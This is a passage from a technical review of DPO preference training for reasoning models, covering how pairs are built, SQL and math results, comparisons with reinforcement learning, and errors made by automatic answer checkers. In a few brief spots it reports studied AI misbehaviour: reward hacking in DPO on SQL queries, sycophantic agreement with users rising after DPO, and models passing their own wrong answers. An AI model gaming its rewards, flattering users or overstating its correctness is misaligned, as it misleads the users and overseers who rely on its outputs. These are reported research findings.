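Randomising the digits in correct steps is the cruder way to make rejected steps, but it works better on mathematics than having a weaker model write them. A weaker model sometimes writes a valid step, so Lahlou and colleagues randomised the digits in its steps too, to avoid labelling valid steps as mistakes. The two methods therefore differ mainly in wording. If only the digits differ, DPO has to use the numbers to tell the chosen step from the rejected one, but if another model wrote the rejected step, DPO can use style instead, which probably teaches the model little arithmetic. This would also explain why tripling the number of weak-model steps made the results worse.

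The gains are modest. The best result on GSM8K is 4.6 points above the starting model, and the 3.5-point gain on AQuA amounts to nine of its 254 test questions. The method also helped Mistral-7B, which started at 38.5% on GSM8K. When trained on the same random-digit pairs, DPO beat three related losses, the best of which reached 56.4%. But a model wouldn't make random-digit errors itself, which probably limits how much it can learn from them.

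Researchers can also create the chosen trace by editing one the model wrote. An and colleagues, who trained a small reasoning model to prefer trimmed traces, split each trace at words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" and made the model answer immediately at each split, ten times. They cut the trace at the earliest point where all ten answers were right, had the model write a short ending, and used a second model to remove segments that contributed nothing. For traces that were already correct, this reduced the computation spent on attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, by 47%. It also turned 15.6% of the incorrect traces into correct ones, because the model could already give the right answer partway through those traces but had kept reasoning and reached a wrong one. Failed traces can therefore be used to make chosen traces as well as rejected ones.

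### A task where the pairs contained no reasoning

In the text-to-SQL task, a model reads a question and a description of a database and writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. The usual datasets supply the correct query for each question but no reasoning. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, tried the standard procedure on this task with ten open models of 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the correct queries in Bird, a benchmark built on large real-world databases. They then sampled new queries and labelled a query correct if it returned the same result as the reference query. Finally, they trained each model on one random pair per question, made up of a correct and an incorrect query.

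DPO made six of the ten models worse under greedy decoding, and average accuracy across the ten fell by 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues tried other values of $\beta$, a different loss function, and an added imitation term like the one that made DPO work on GSM8K. None of these changes gained more than 1.5 points.

Then they had GPT-4o-mini write a chain of thought leading to each reference query, and repeated the procedure with the reasoning included. DPO now improved all ten models, by 0.8 to 4.5 points and 2.6 on average. Imitating better data doesn't fully explain the benefit, because after imitation alone the chains of thought had helped five of the models and hurt the other five. DPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, from 58.8% to 59.0% on bare queries, but from 57.4% to 61.9% with chains of thought. The benefit persisted when Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote the reasoning, so it didn't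 depend on having a strong model do so.

When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on bare queries, without chains of thought, its accuracy peaked early in DPO training and then fell, while the average implicit reward of its own outputs kept rising. The share of its queries that failed to run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. In one example, the model gave a very high implicit reward to a wrong token that appeared nowhere in the training data. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. It also looks like the harmful form of likelihood displacement, where probability shifts from both traces in a pair to something worse. With chains of thought, the share of queries that failed to run fell from 7.6% to 5.1%, and the implicit reward levelled off when accuracy did.

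It is less clear why reasoning makes such a difference. The improvement was large for planning errors, such as joining two tables directly when they are connected only through a third. DPO corrected 32% of these join errors with reasoning and 16% without. Presumably, when the model writes out a plan, training can correct the mistake there before it reaches the query.

DPO on queries without reasoning still raised the accuracy of all ten models, by 0.3 to 1.9 points, when Liu and colleagues sampled queries at a temperature of 1.0 instead of decoding greedily. So training on these pairs helped, but mostly by making the models less likely to sample a wrong query by chance.

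### Training a model to check answers

The same procedure can train a model to judge solutions. Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, compared this with ordinary training, using Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. Their forward pairs contrast correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems. Their backward pairs contrast two written checks of a proposed answer to a problem, one ending in the right verdict (PASS or FAIL) and the other in the wrong one. They made the data from 2,000 problems, with up to five attempts at each to find both a correct and an incorrect solution. They trained about 0.25% as many parameters as the model contains, and each run took about an hour on one GPU.

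Forward training raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.6%. Backward training left accuracy almost unchanged, at 83.6%, but the model's own check rejected 4.3% of right answers, down from 13.4%. The paper calls this the false positive rate, but under the definitions used so far, these rejections are false negatives. The table gives the corresponding numbers of problems, calculated from the percentages and the test sample sizes.

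| Training | Problems tested | Wrong answers | Wrong answers marked FAIL | Right answers marked FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 59 | 40 (67.8%) | 39 (13.4%) |
| Forward | 350 | 47 | 21 (44.7%) | 31 (10.2%) |
| Backward | 250 | 41 | 19 (46.3%) | 9 (4.3%) |

After forward training, the model solved 12 more problems, a gain small enough that it could be due to luck. Luck is less likely to explain the fall in acknowledged errors. The model marked about two thirds of its wrong answers as FAIL before training, and fewer than half after either kind of training.

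After training, answers that pass the model's own check are slightly less likely to be right, even though the forward-trained model solves more problems. Before training, 7.0% of the answers that passed were wrong, compared with 8.7% after forward training and 9.9% after backward training. These differences amount to only a few problems each, so their direction is more informative than their size.

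Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference training makes models more confident. Alternatively, training may have removed the forward-trained model's easily spotted errors and left the subtle ones. But that wouldn't explain the backward-trained model, which made errors at nearly the original rate and whose acknowledgements fell just as far. Backward training may have taught the model to mark answers PASS more often. The model marked 11% of all answers FAIL, compared with 23% before training. Since it solves most problems, PASS may have been the right verdict in most of the training pairs.

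### Where preference training stands now

Open training recipes still use DPO, but as one of several stages. *Tulu 3* (2024) used imitation, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with a checker. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) followed the same order. *Olmo 3* documents a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with all their training data. Ettinger and colleagues note that two other open reasoning models, OpenThoughts3 and S1, used only imitation, while SmolLM3 used imitation and DPO but no reinforcement learning.

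These recipes still use DPO, but their pairs mostly do not come from the procedure at the start of this section, which matches a model's own correct traces with its incorrect ones. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 used a model judge to compare responses from a pool of models. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen trace from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, without checking whether either was correct. The reinforcement learning stage later uses outcome labels on the model's own traces as rewards.

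DPO can also introduce unwanted habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo-3-7B agrees with a user when it shouldn't. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Pairs from a strong and a weak model raised the rate more than pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

### How does it compare with reinforcement learning?

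Ettinger and colleagues ran the stages separately on their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The average covers these and seven other benchmarks.

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
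| Imitation, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Imitation, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Imitation, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone did slightly better than reinforcement learning alone, and using both did best. DPO improved coding more, and the two tied on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning improved instruction following more, where its checkers reward exactly what IFEval measures.

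The comparison doesn't control for data or compute. The scores come from a single run of each recipe, with reinforcement learning stopped after 1,000 steps. The DPO stage learned from a much larger model's traces, while the reinforcement learning stage used only its own traces and the checkers' scores. The 0.8-point difference between the averages is therefore weak evidence of which loss is better. A more useful result is that DPO gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. The model that had been through DPO kept its lead on benchmarks that reinforcement learning didn't improve. Where reinforcement learning did help, the model without DPO caught up or came close, and it finished half a point ahead on IFEval.

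DPO might narrow the range of solutions a model tries, leaving subsequent reinforcement learning less to work with. Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO did make the model's outputs less varied, but it also raised the chance that at least one of up to 32 attempts at an AIME problem would succeed.

Reinforcement learning adds more accuracy than DPO when enough compute is available. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model scored 70.7% on AIME 2025 after DPO and 72.5% after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues continued to 2,300 steps, which raised the score to 78.1%, and the model was still improving when they ran out of compute. With DPO, they made a single pass through the pairs and found that stopping early was important. The version of the model that answers without a long chain of thought scored 8.2% on AIME 2025 after imitation, 23.3% after DPO and 57.9%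 after reinforcement learning.

*Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) gives a closer comparison for correct and incorrect pairs, using models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-7B, under the same limits on initial training data. Average mathematics scores were 46.9 for repeated rounds of DPO, 47.8 for the paper's own version of DPO, which reuses its data more intensively, and 45.7 for Simple-RL-Zero, a reinforcement learning system. The paper's version used 8,000 pairs and took two days on one GPU. The differences are small and come from researchers evaluating their own method, and Simple-RL-Zero is only one implementation of reinforcement learning. Still, the results suggest that DPO can match reinforcement learning on mathematics for a 7-billion-parameter model and a small budget.

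Most of the difference in compute between reinforcement learning and DPO comes from generating text. When Ettinger and colleagues trained their reasoning models with reinforcement learning, the traces averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Generating them took about 5 times as much compute as the parameter updates for the larger model, and about 14 times as much for the smaller one. DPO also needs long traces, but it can generate them once and use them for a whole round.

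### What fixed pairs lose as the model changes

That saving has a drawback, because the traces in a fixed set of pairs come from an earlier version of the model. If the log-probability of a rejected trace has fallen by 12, as in the earlier example where both traces fall, the trace is now about 160,000 times less likely than when the model wrote it. Lowering its probability further has almost no direct effect on accuracy, since the model would almost never write it, but can still do harm indirectly by shifting probability to unlabelled traces.

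Meanwhile, the model may have started making different mistakes. Suppose it used to get the last multiplication wrong in the face-mask problem, and training has fixed that. If it now tends to leave out the fact that the man goes out three times a day, no pair in the file penalises the new error, because the old model rarely made it. The DPO loss can then keep falling while accuracy stalls or drops. Liu and colleagues saw this in their models without chains of thought, whose implicit reward kept rising after their accuracy had peaked.

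The chosen traces in a fixed set of pairs also become outdated. A correct trace from early training may use a clumsy method that the model has since replaced with a better one, and the pair still pushes the model towards the old method. A new round removes both problems by sampling from the current model and resetting the reference model to match it. This is probably why, in Pang and colleagues' experiments, a second round helped more than doubling the number of pairs.

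Reinforcement learning refreshes its traces far more often than DPO. Ettinger and colleagues also discarded every group of traces that had all earned the same reward and kept sampling until the batch was full, so that each update had both successes and failures to learn from. The model's parameters could change while a trace was still being written, so their traces could be a few updates old, whereas DPO's can be up to a whole round old. Once the model solves nearly all the problems every time, new rounds do not help and harder problems are needed, because neither method has any failures left to learn from.

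## Is it the correctness label that does the work?

The Olmo 3 reasoning models improved after training on preference pairs whose answers nobody had checked, with a strong model's trace as chosen and a weak model's as rejected. The gains from preference pairs may therefore not depend on the model learning what separates right answers from wrong ones, which is the usual explanation. One could test this explanation by changing only the labels while keeping the problems and the source of the traces fixed.

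### Right and wrong in all four combinations

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Nemotron-8B, an open reasoning model. The smaller Nemotron-4B generated all the traces, and every set of pairs used the same 3,500 mathematics problems. The sets covered all four combinations of correct and incorrect traces, including the reverse of the usual one, with the incorrect trace marked as preferred and the correct one as rejected.

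| Chosen | Rejected | Mathematics | STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | incorrect | 73.0% (highest) | 57.26% |
| correct | correct | in between | 56.72% |
| incorrect | correct | in between | 56.63% |
| incorrect | incorrect | 71.9% (lowest) | 57.09% |

The base model averaged about 71.1% across seven mathematics benchmarks. It averaged about 56.7% on the two STEM benchmarks, which cover science and engineering questions that the training pairs did not include, so the pairs whose rejected trace was correct barely improved the STEM score.

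Training on reversed pairs, with incorrect traces chosen over correct ones, also improved mathematics performance, which is surprising. In DPO, swapping the chosen and rejected traces exactly reverses the first update, so if a small step on the original pairs raises accuracy, a small step on the reversed pairs should lower it by about as much. Pairs with matching labels raise a similar problem, because the first updates cancel out on average if the choice between two correct traces is random. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from something other than the contrast between correct and incorrect traces.

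The results could partly be noise. A rough calculation from the sizes of the seven benchmarks suggests that sampling the answers alone gives each mathematics average a random error of up to 0.7 points. The difference between two models then has an error of up to 1 point, and the best and worst sets are only 1.1 points apart. Lee and colleagues also kept the best-performing checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each run. If they chose it using these same benchmarks, the selection would raise all four scores whatever the labels were. With a random error of 0.7 points, the best of three equally good checkpoints would score about 0.6 points too high on average.

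Lee and colleagues conclude that correctness contributes to the gain but does not dominate it. Their results could also support a larger role for correctness. Training on the usual pairs improved on the base model by 1.9 points, while training on pairs with two incorrect traces improved on it by 0.8, so more than half of the gain disappeared without a correct trace to prefer.

On STEM, the label of the rejected trace seemed to matter more than that of the chosen one. Sets with an incorrect rejected trace scored 0.5 points higher on average, while sets with a correct chosen trace scored 0.1 points higher. This fits the finding that DPO often works mainly by lowering the probability of rejected traces, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

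### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

Another possibility is that correctness is one of many differences a model can learn from. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposed that a preference pair can improve a model even when neither response is better than what the model already writes. Training the model to imitate the chosen response would be useless or harmful, but training it to prefer that response to a worse one can still help, because the difference between the two, which they call the delta, points towards something better than either.

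They first tested this on a feature that is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response, and they trained it on responses with two or three.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitation of responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

No response in this DPO training had more than three headings, yet the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. The last row is a control, in which DPO on pairs with no difference in headings changed almost nothing.

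The effect was much smaller for general quality. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. This raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it instead to imitate its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preference pairs lowered it to 63.2.

They also proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each model is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the cosine $\alpha$ between that vector and the true one, $\theta^*$. If the two teachers $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are scaled to length one, then

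$$\langle\theta_c-\theta_r,\theta^*\rangle=\alpha_c-\alpha_r,$$

which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better of the two. With cosines of 0.3 and 0.1, for example, the teachers are right about 60% and 53% of the time, but the difference between them still points partly towards the truth. It can therefore improve a student that is already right 80% of the time. The difference also contains the teachers' errors. When the vectors have many dimensions, these are usually almost perpendicular to the student's errors, so they do little harm unless training goes on too long.

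At a larger scale, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The original pairs came from much stronger models and a GPT-4o judge. In the new pairs, the preferred response always came from Qwen2.5 3B and the rejected one from Qwen2.5 1.5B. Training on the new pairs raised the model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

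Qwen2.5 3B, which supplied the preferred responses, was weak only on average. It scores 63.1% on MATH, twice the trained model's original 31.2%, so the trained model's rise to 42.6% could be ordinary learning from a better teacher. GSM8K gives cleaner evidence. Qwen2.5 1.5B solves only 66.2% of GSM8K problems, but training the model to prefer its responses to those of Qwen2.5 0.5B raised the trained model's score from 76.0% to 79.8%.

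Training does not always help, even when the preferred response is better than the rejected one. Training the Tülu model to prefer responses from Qwen2.5 72B over those from the 32B or 14B model made it worse, and the likelihood it gave to both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are much better than the model's own, lowering the likelihood of the rejected one suppresses good behaviour. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on pairs of responses from two Qwen3 models of different sizes changed its average score by less than 1%.

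Reversing the pairs removed the gain for Geng and colleagues but not for Lee and colleagues. This may be because Geng and colleagues paired outputs from two models of different sizes, which differ consistently in many ways, whereas Lee and colleagues paired correct and incorrect traces from the same model, which may differ in little besides the mistake. Reversing pairs that differ so little would then do less damage. That could explain why Lee and colleagues' reversed pairs did no harm, but not why they helped.

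### Better reasoning, or just more right answers?

Lee and colleagues also tested the hypothesis on reasoning traces. They trained Nemotron-8B to prefer traces from s1-7B to traces from s1-3B, two open reasoning models, without checking whether the traces were correct. They compared this with training it to prefer correct to incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. The two sets of pairs improved its mathematics by similar amounts. Imitating the preferred traces helped only when they came from DeepSeek-R1. Ettinger and colleagues similarly found that further imitation of Qwen3 32B's traces made Olmo 3 worse, but training it to prefer those traces to much weaker ones made it better.

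The unchecked pairs still carry information about correctness, because the larger model is right more often. On MATH problems, s1-7B scores 80.0% and s1-3B scores 61.0%. If their errors were independent, only the chosen trace would be right in 31% of pairs, and only the rejected trace in 12%. In the other 57%, both would be right or both wrong. Model size would therefore serve as a noisy correctness label, favouring the correct trace in about 72% of the pairs where only one is correct. The experiment shows that DPO doesn't need a checker, but it doesn't rule out that DPO is still learning from differences in correctness.

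When Lee and colleagues kept s1-3B as the rejected model and replaced the chosen model, s1-7B, with stronger ones, mathematics scores barely changed, while STEM and coding scores rose. They also had a language model, GPT-OSS-120b, rate the traces from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including step coherence, which is whether each step follows logically from the one before. The average gap in step coherence between chosen and rejected traces grew from 0.96 points with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B, and the gaps in the other four qualities grew too.

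They then used the ratings to select from 16,500 pairs in which s1-32B's response was preferred to s1-3B's. For each quality, they took the pairs with the largest gap in ratings. The best sets of 1,000 pairs raised accuracy on hard mathematics by up to 2.3 points. Sets of 5,000 came within 0.65 points of the 60% accuracy achieved with the full set. Selecting by step coherence most consistently gave the best or nearly the best results.

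This doesn't show that coherence matters more than correctness. s1-32B solves 55.0% of the 2024 AIME problems and s1-3B solves 4.8%, so many of the pairs with the largest gaps probably contrast a right answer with a wrong one. The judge may also rate a trace as incoherent because its answer is wrong. The ratings also don't separate the five qualities well. Of the top 1,000 pairs for step coherence, 87.1% were also in the top 1,000 for strategy coherence, which rates the overall plan.

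### Long reasoning against short

A pair can also contrast two right answers. In *Thinking Preference Optimization*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5-7B model that had already learned to imitate long traces. They used long traces from DeepSeek-R1 as the preferred responses and short ones from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the rejected responses. The two final answers matched in 8,080 of the 10,080 pairs, so about 80% of the pairs did not differ in outcome.

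| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO | Change in average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.8% | 83.4% | +35.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 26.7% | +10.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 35.4% | 36.9% | +35.6% |
| GSM8K | 93.9% | 93.0% | +22.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 44.5% | 46.9% | +26.2% |
| Average | 55.3% | 57.4% | +25.9% |

The paper's headline 8.6% improvement in accuracy is an average of relative changes. The average score rose by 2.1 points, and nearly two thirds of that came from answering two more of the 30 AIME questions correctly. A model that DeepSeek had trained answered four fewer AIME questions correctly after the same treatment, although its MATH-500 score rose from 87.4% to 91.2%.

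Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *[Research Preview] Thinking Preference Optimization*, tested an earlier version of the method that kept only pairs in which both answers were correct. With 5,000 such pairs, a version of Llama-3.1-8B improved from 23.0% to 28.4% on MATH-500, and two other versions gained 1.4 and 1.6 points. So training on pairs that don't differ in correctness can make a model more accurate, at least when the chosen traces come from a better reasoner.

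Length is an unlikely cause. An and colleagues trained a model to prefer trimmed traces to long ones, and its accuracy also rose. When Yang and colleagues compared sets of 1,000 pairs with different gaps in length, the smallest gap gave the best overall result, though most of that advantage again came from AIME. The long traces also contain more self-checking, with words like "wait" and "hmm". DPO can teach a model any difference that is consistent across the pairs, and here the length, self-checking and source of the traces all changed together.

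### When random rewards raise accuracy

Researchers have had a similar dispute about reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by coin toss. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised the score by 24.1 points. The coin-toss and wrong-label rewards usually failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

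Random rewards should cancel out, because every trace is as likely to score above its problem's average as below it. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability, often to 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6, but one at 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore favours tokens the model is already likely to write.

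One such tendency was useful for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions even though it couldn't run the code. Its solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to over 90%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved accuracy, which rose or fell depending on the random seed.

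Others suspect that the model had memorised the benchmark. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, it reproduced none. They then trained it on freshly generated arithmetic, where only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They also found that the standard chat format lowered the model's starting score, so part of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise hypothesises that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers.

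Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculated that the bias from clipping is too weak to teach the model anything useful, and found gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models as well. They suggest that a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong traces for a random reward to reinforce, so the training harms it less.

That can't be the whole explanation either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same OLMo 2 model, saved at different points in its original training, on identical traces with identical random rewards. They tested both on synthetic arithmetic, which neither could have memorised.

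| Source of traces | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain over 16 runs | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same traces and rewards, so the result depends on what the model can already nearly do. Mao and colleagues think random updates sometimes reinforce a useful ability that the model has but rarely uses. The gap between the average and the best run shows that training on noise can occasionally produce a much better model, so reporting only the best run will make the noise look useful.

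DPO has no such clipping rule, so clipping can't explain why the reversed pairs improved Nemotron-8B. Memorised benchmarks, a poorly measured starting score and lucky runs could affect either method. Nemotron-8B also had little room to improve, having scored 91.2% on MATH-500 before training. A weaker model might depend more on the labels, as the OLMo 2 models in Shao and colleagues' experiments did.

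### Controls that would separate correctness from the rest

The most useful missing control would keep every pair of correct and incorrect traces but choose the preferred trace at random. Comparing this with training on the usual pairs and on the same pairs reversed would separate the effect of the correctness label from the effect of running DPO on those traces at all.

| Labels on the same pairs | Expected if correctness causes the gain | Expected if the label is irrelevant |
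|---|---|---|
| Correct trace chosen | accuracy rises | accuracy rises |
| Coin toss | little change | same rise |
| Incorrect trace chosen | accuracy falls | same rise |

A real result could fall between the last two columns, and the difference between the first two rows would then measure how much the label adds. Each version needs several runs, the same number of training steps, and checkpoints chosen on separate problems. If sampling answers were the only source of error, at 0.7 points per run, four runs of each version would reduce the error in the difference between two versions to about 0.5 points.

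The traces within each pair should also match in length, style and source. The random-digit pairs of Lahlou and colleagues come close, and the gains from them are some of the better evidence that a model can learn from a contrast in correctness alone. However, part of what the model learned may have been to avoid implausible numbers.

To separate the effect of correctness from that of general quality, researchers could pair a strong model's incorrect trace with a weak model's correct one for the same problem, then train one copy of a model to prefer the incorrect traces and another to prefer the correct ones. If preferring the strong model's incorrect traces raised accuracy more, the quality of the reasoning would matter more than the correctness of the answer. Tests of selection by step coherence should compare the selected traces with random sets of the same size and the same mix of right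 and wrong answers. All these tests should cover several model families, including weaker models, and use problems written after the models' original training.

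## When does an automatic checker misjudge a final answer?

Testing what the correctness label contributes requires accurate labels, and most labels come from a rule checker. Here, a trace counts as correct if its final answer is correct, regardless of its reasoning. A false negative can put a correct trace on the rejected side of a preference pair, and a false positive can put an incorrect trace on the chosen side.

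### From a trace to a verdict

Rule checkers usually work in stages, trying a more flexible comparison when a stricter one finds no match.

| Stage | What the checker does | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | finds the final answer in the trace | reads 109/33 as 33 |
| Normalisation | removes spaces, units and formatting | leaves the full stop in "12." |
| String comparison | looks for identical text | finds no match between 1/2 and 0.5 |
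| Numeric comparison | converts both answers to numbers and allows a small difference | accepts 10,001 for 10,000 |
| Symbolic comparison | uses algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal | crashes on a set such as {1, 2} |

Extracting the answer is easy when the model puts it in a box, as prompts usually ask. When there is no box, some checkers take the last number in the text. They read 109/33 as 33, so they reject the answer if the reference is 109/33 and would accept it if the reference were 33. They would also read "12 masks in 2 days" as 2. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors and cites a finding from the Tülu 3 project that extraction alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

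Numeric comparison settles 1/2 against 0.5, but it needs a tolerance, because a decimal such as 0.33333 is never exactly 1/3. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker that accepts an answer $a$ for a reference $b$ when

$$|a-b|\le 10^{-4}\,|b|.$$

If the answer is off by one, the left side is 1, so the condition holds whenever $b$ is at least 10,000. As expected, the checker rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 that it could parse and accepted every one from 10,000 up. But in a counting problem, an off-by-one answer is wrong however large the correct count is, so 10,001 is still incorrect when the count is 10,000.

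Symbolic comparison subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the result simplifies to zero. It can match $(x+1)^2$ with $x^2+2x+1$, but only after a parser has turned the text into algebra. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 when the reference is 1/3. Whether two answers match can also depend on the question. "(1, 3)" can mean a point or all the numbers between 1 and 3, and a parser cannot determine which from the answer alone.

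A checker can also fail to return any verdict. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) mentions that PRIME, a popular rule-based checker, sometimes stalled. If a labelling program treats a crash or timeout as a rejection, a correct answer that triggers one becomes a false negative.

### Rewriting the reference answer

Xin measured these failures without needing anyone to judge an answer. She took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote each in ways that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a space or writing a fraction as a decimal, so any rejection of these rewrites is an error. She also made rewrites that changed the answer, to catch false positives. The test produced 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Xin scored each checker only on the forms of answer it is supposed to handle.

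About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic, because forms such as sets and intervals are rare in the usual datasets. The last column excludes the synthetic answers. Math-Verify is an open-source checker from the company Hugging Face, and LaTeX is the standard notation for typesetting mathematics.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Accepted, dataset answers only |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87.8% |
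| String, then numeric, then symbolic | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (default) | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% |

The two Math-Verify rows come from the same software with a different setting, yet their verdicts differed on 49.9% of the rewrites. An accuracy figure on a benchmark therefore depends on how the researchers configured their checker, which they seldom report. The string normaliser leads only when the synthetic answers are included.

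Changes to whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop at the end, caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's default setting. This is partly because such changes made up half of the tests, but Math-Verify also rejected 37% of them and only about 3% of the other rewrites. The three-stage checker accepted every equivalent rewrite that it could judge without crashing, but it crashed on the rest, including every set and every unreduced fraction.

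These percentages help identify which errors would be easy to fix. They are not error rates for real traces, since models add stray full stops less often than Xin did.

### What rule checkers reject in practice

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the automatic checker PRIME on real model answers. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model attempted each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and PRIME rejected 226,000 properly boxed answers. Two other language models then marked the rejected answers again, and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if both models judged it correct. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were correct. The researchers read 200 of these 87,000 themselves and disagreed with one. This confirms the wrongful rejections they found, but doesn't show how many they missed.

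A language model assigned the false negatives to seven classes with 31 subclasses. The most common class was language differences, where the answer or the reference contains ordinary words. Next came formatting, such as missing spaces or a different style of bracket, and then notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. The share of rejected answers that were correct also varied by source, and it was more than half in CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school problems.

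Although 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct, the checker rejected a much smaller share of all correct answers. Xu and colleagues sampled about a million answers, so if the remaining 774,000 or so were all accepted and correct, the checker rejected roughly 10% of the correct answers. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because some of the remaining answers had no box.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimated precision and recall directly in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o compare each with its reference. On a sample of 1,000, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators. The researchers then ran three rule checkers on the answers from their strongest model. Precision was above 0.99, so an accepted answer was almost certainly right. Average recall was 0.86 to 0.93 in mathematics, according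 to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, and 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions. The checkers therefore rejected 7% to 14% of correct mathematics answers on average, a range that includes the larger audit's estimate of 10%.

Recall was lowest on the hardest of the four datasets, at 0.78. It was also lower for answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues think this is because only strong models solve problems whose answers are complicated to write down.

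Science questions are harder for rule checkers because the answers come in many forms. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training reasoning models in subjects beyond mathematics, gives three examples of correct answers that a rule checker rejected.

| The question asks for | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| a line in three dimensions | x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t | 4 + 8t, 1 + 2t, 17 − t |
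| two partial pressures | 30.0 torr, 26.3 torr | a sentence giving 30.0 torr for ethanol and 26.32 torr for 1-propanol |
| the work done on a box | 4.9 J | 4.9 N·m |

A programmer could write a rule for each case. The first rule would be that the order of the coordinates identifies them, the second that 26.32 rounds to 26.3, and the third that a joule is a newton metre. But there is no clear point at which the list of rules would be complete.

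### How model judges err

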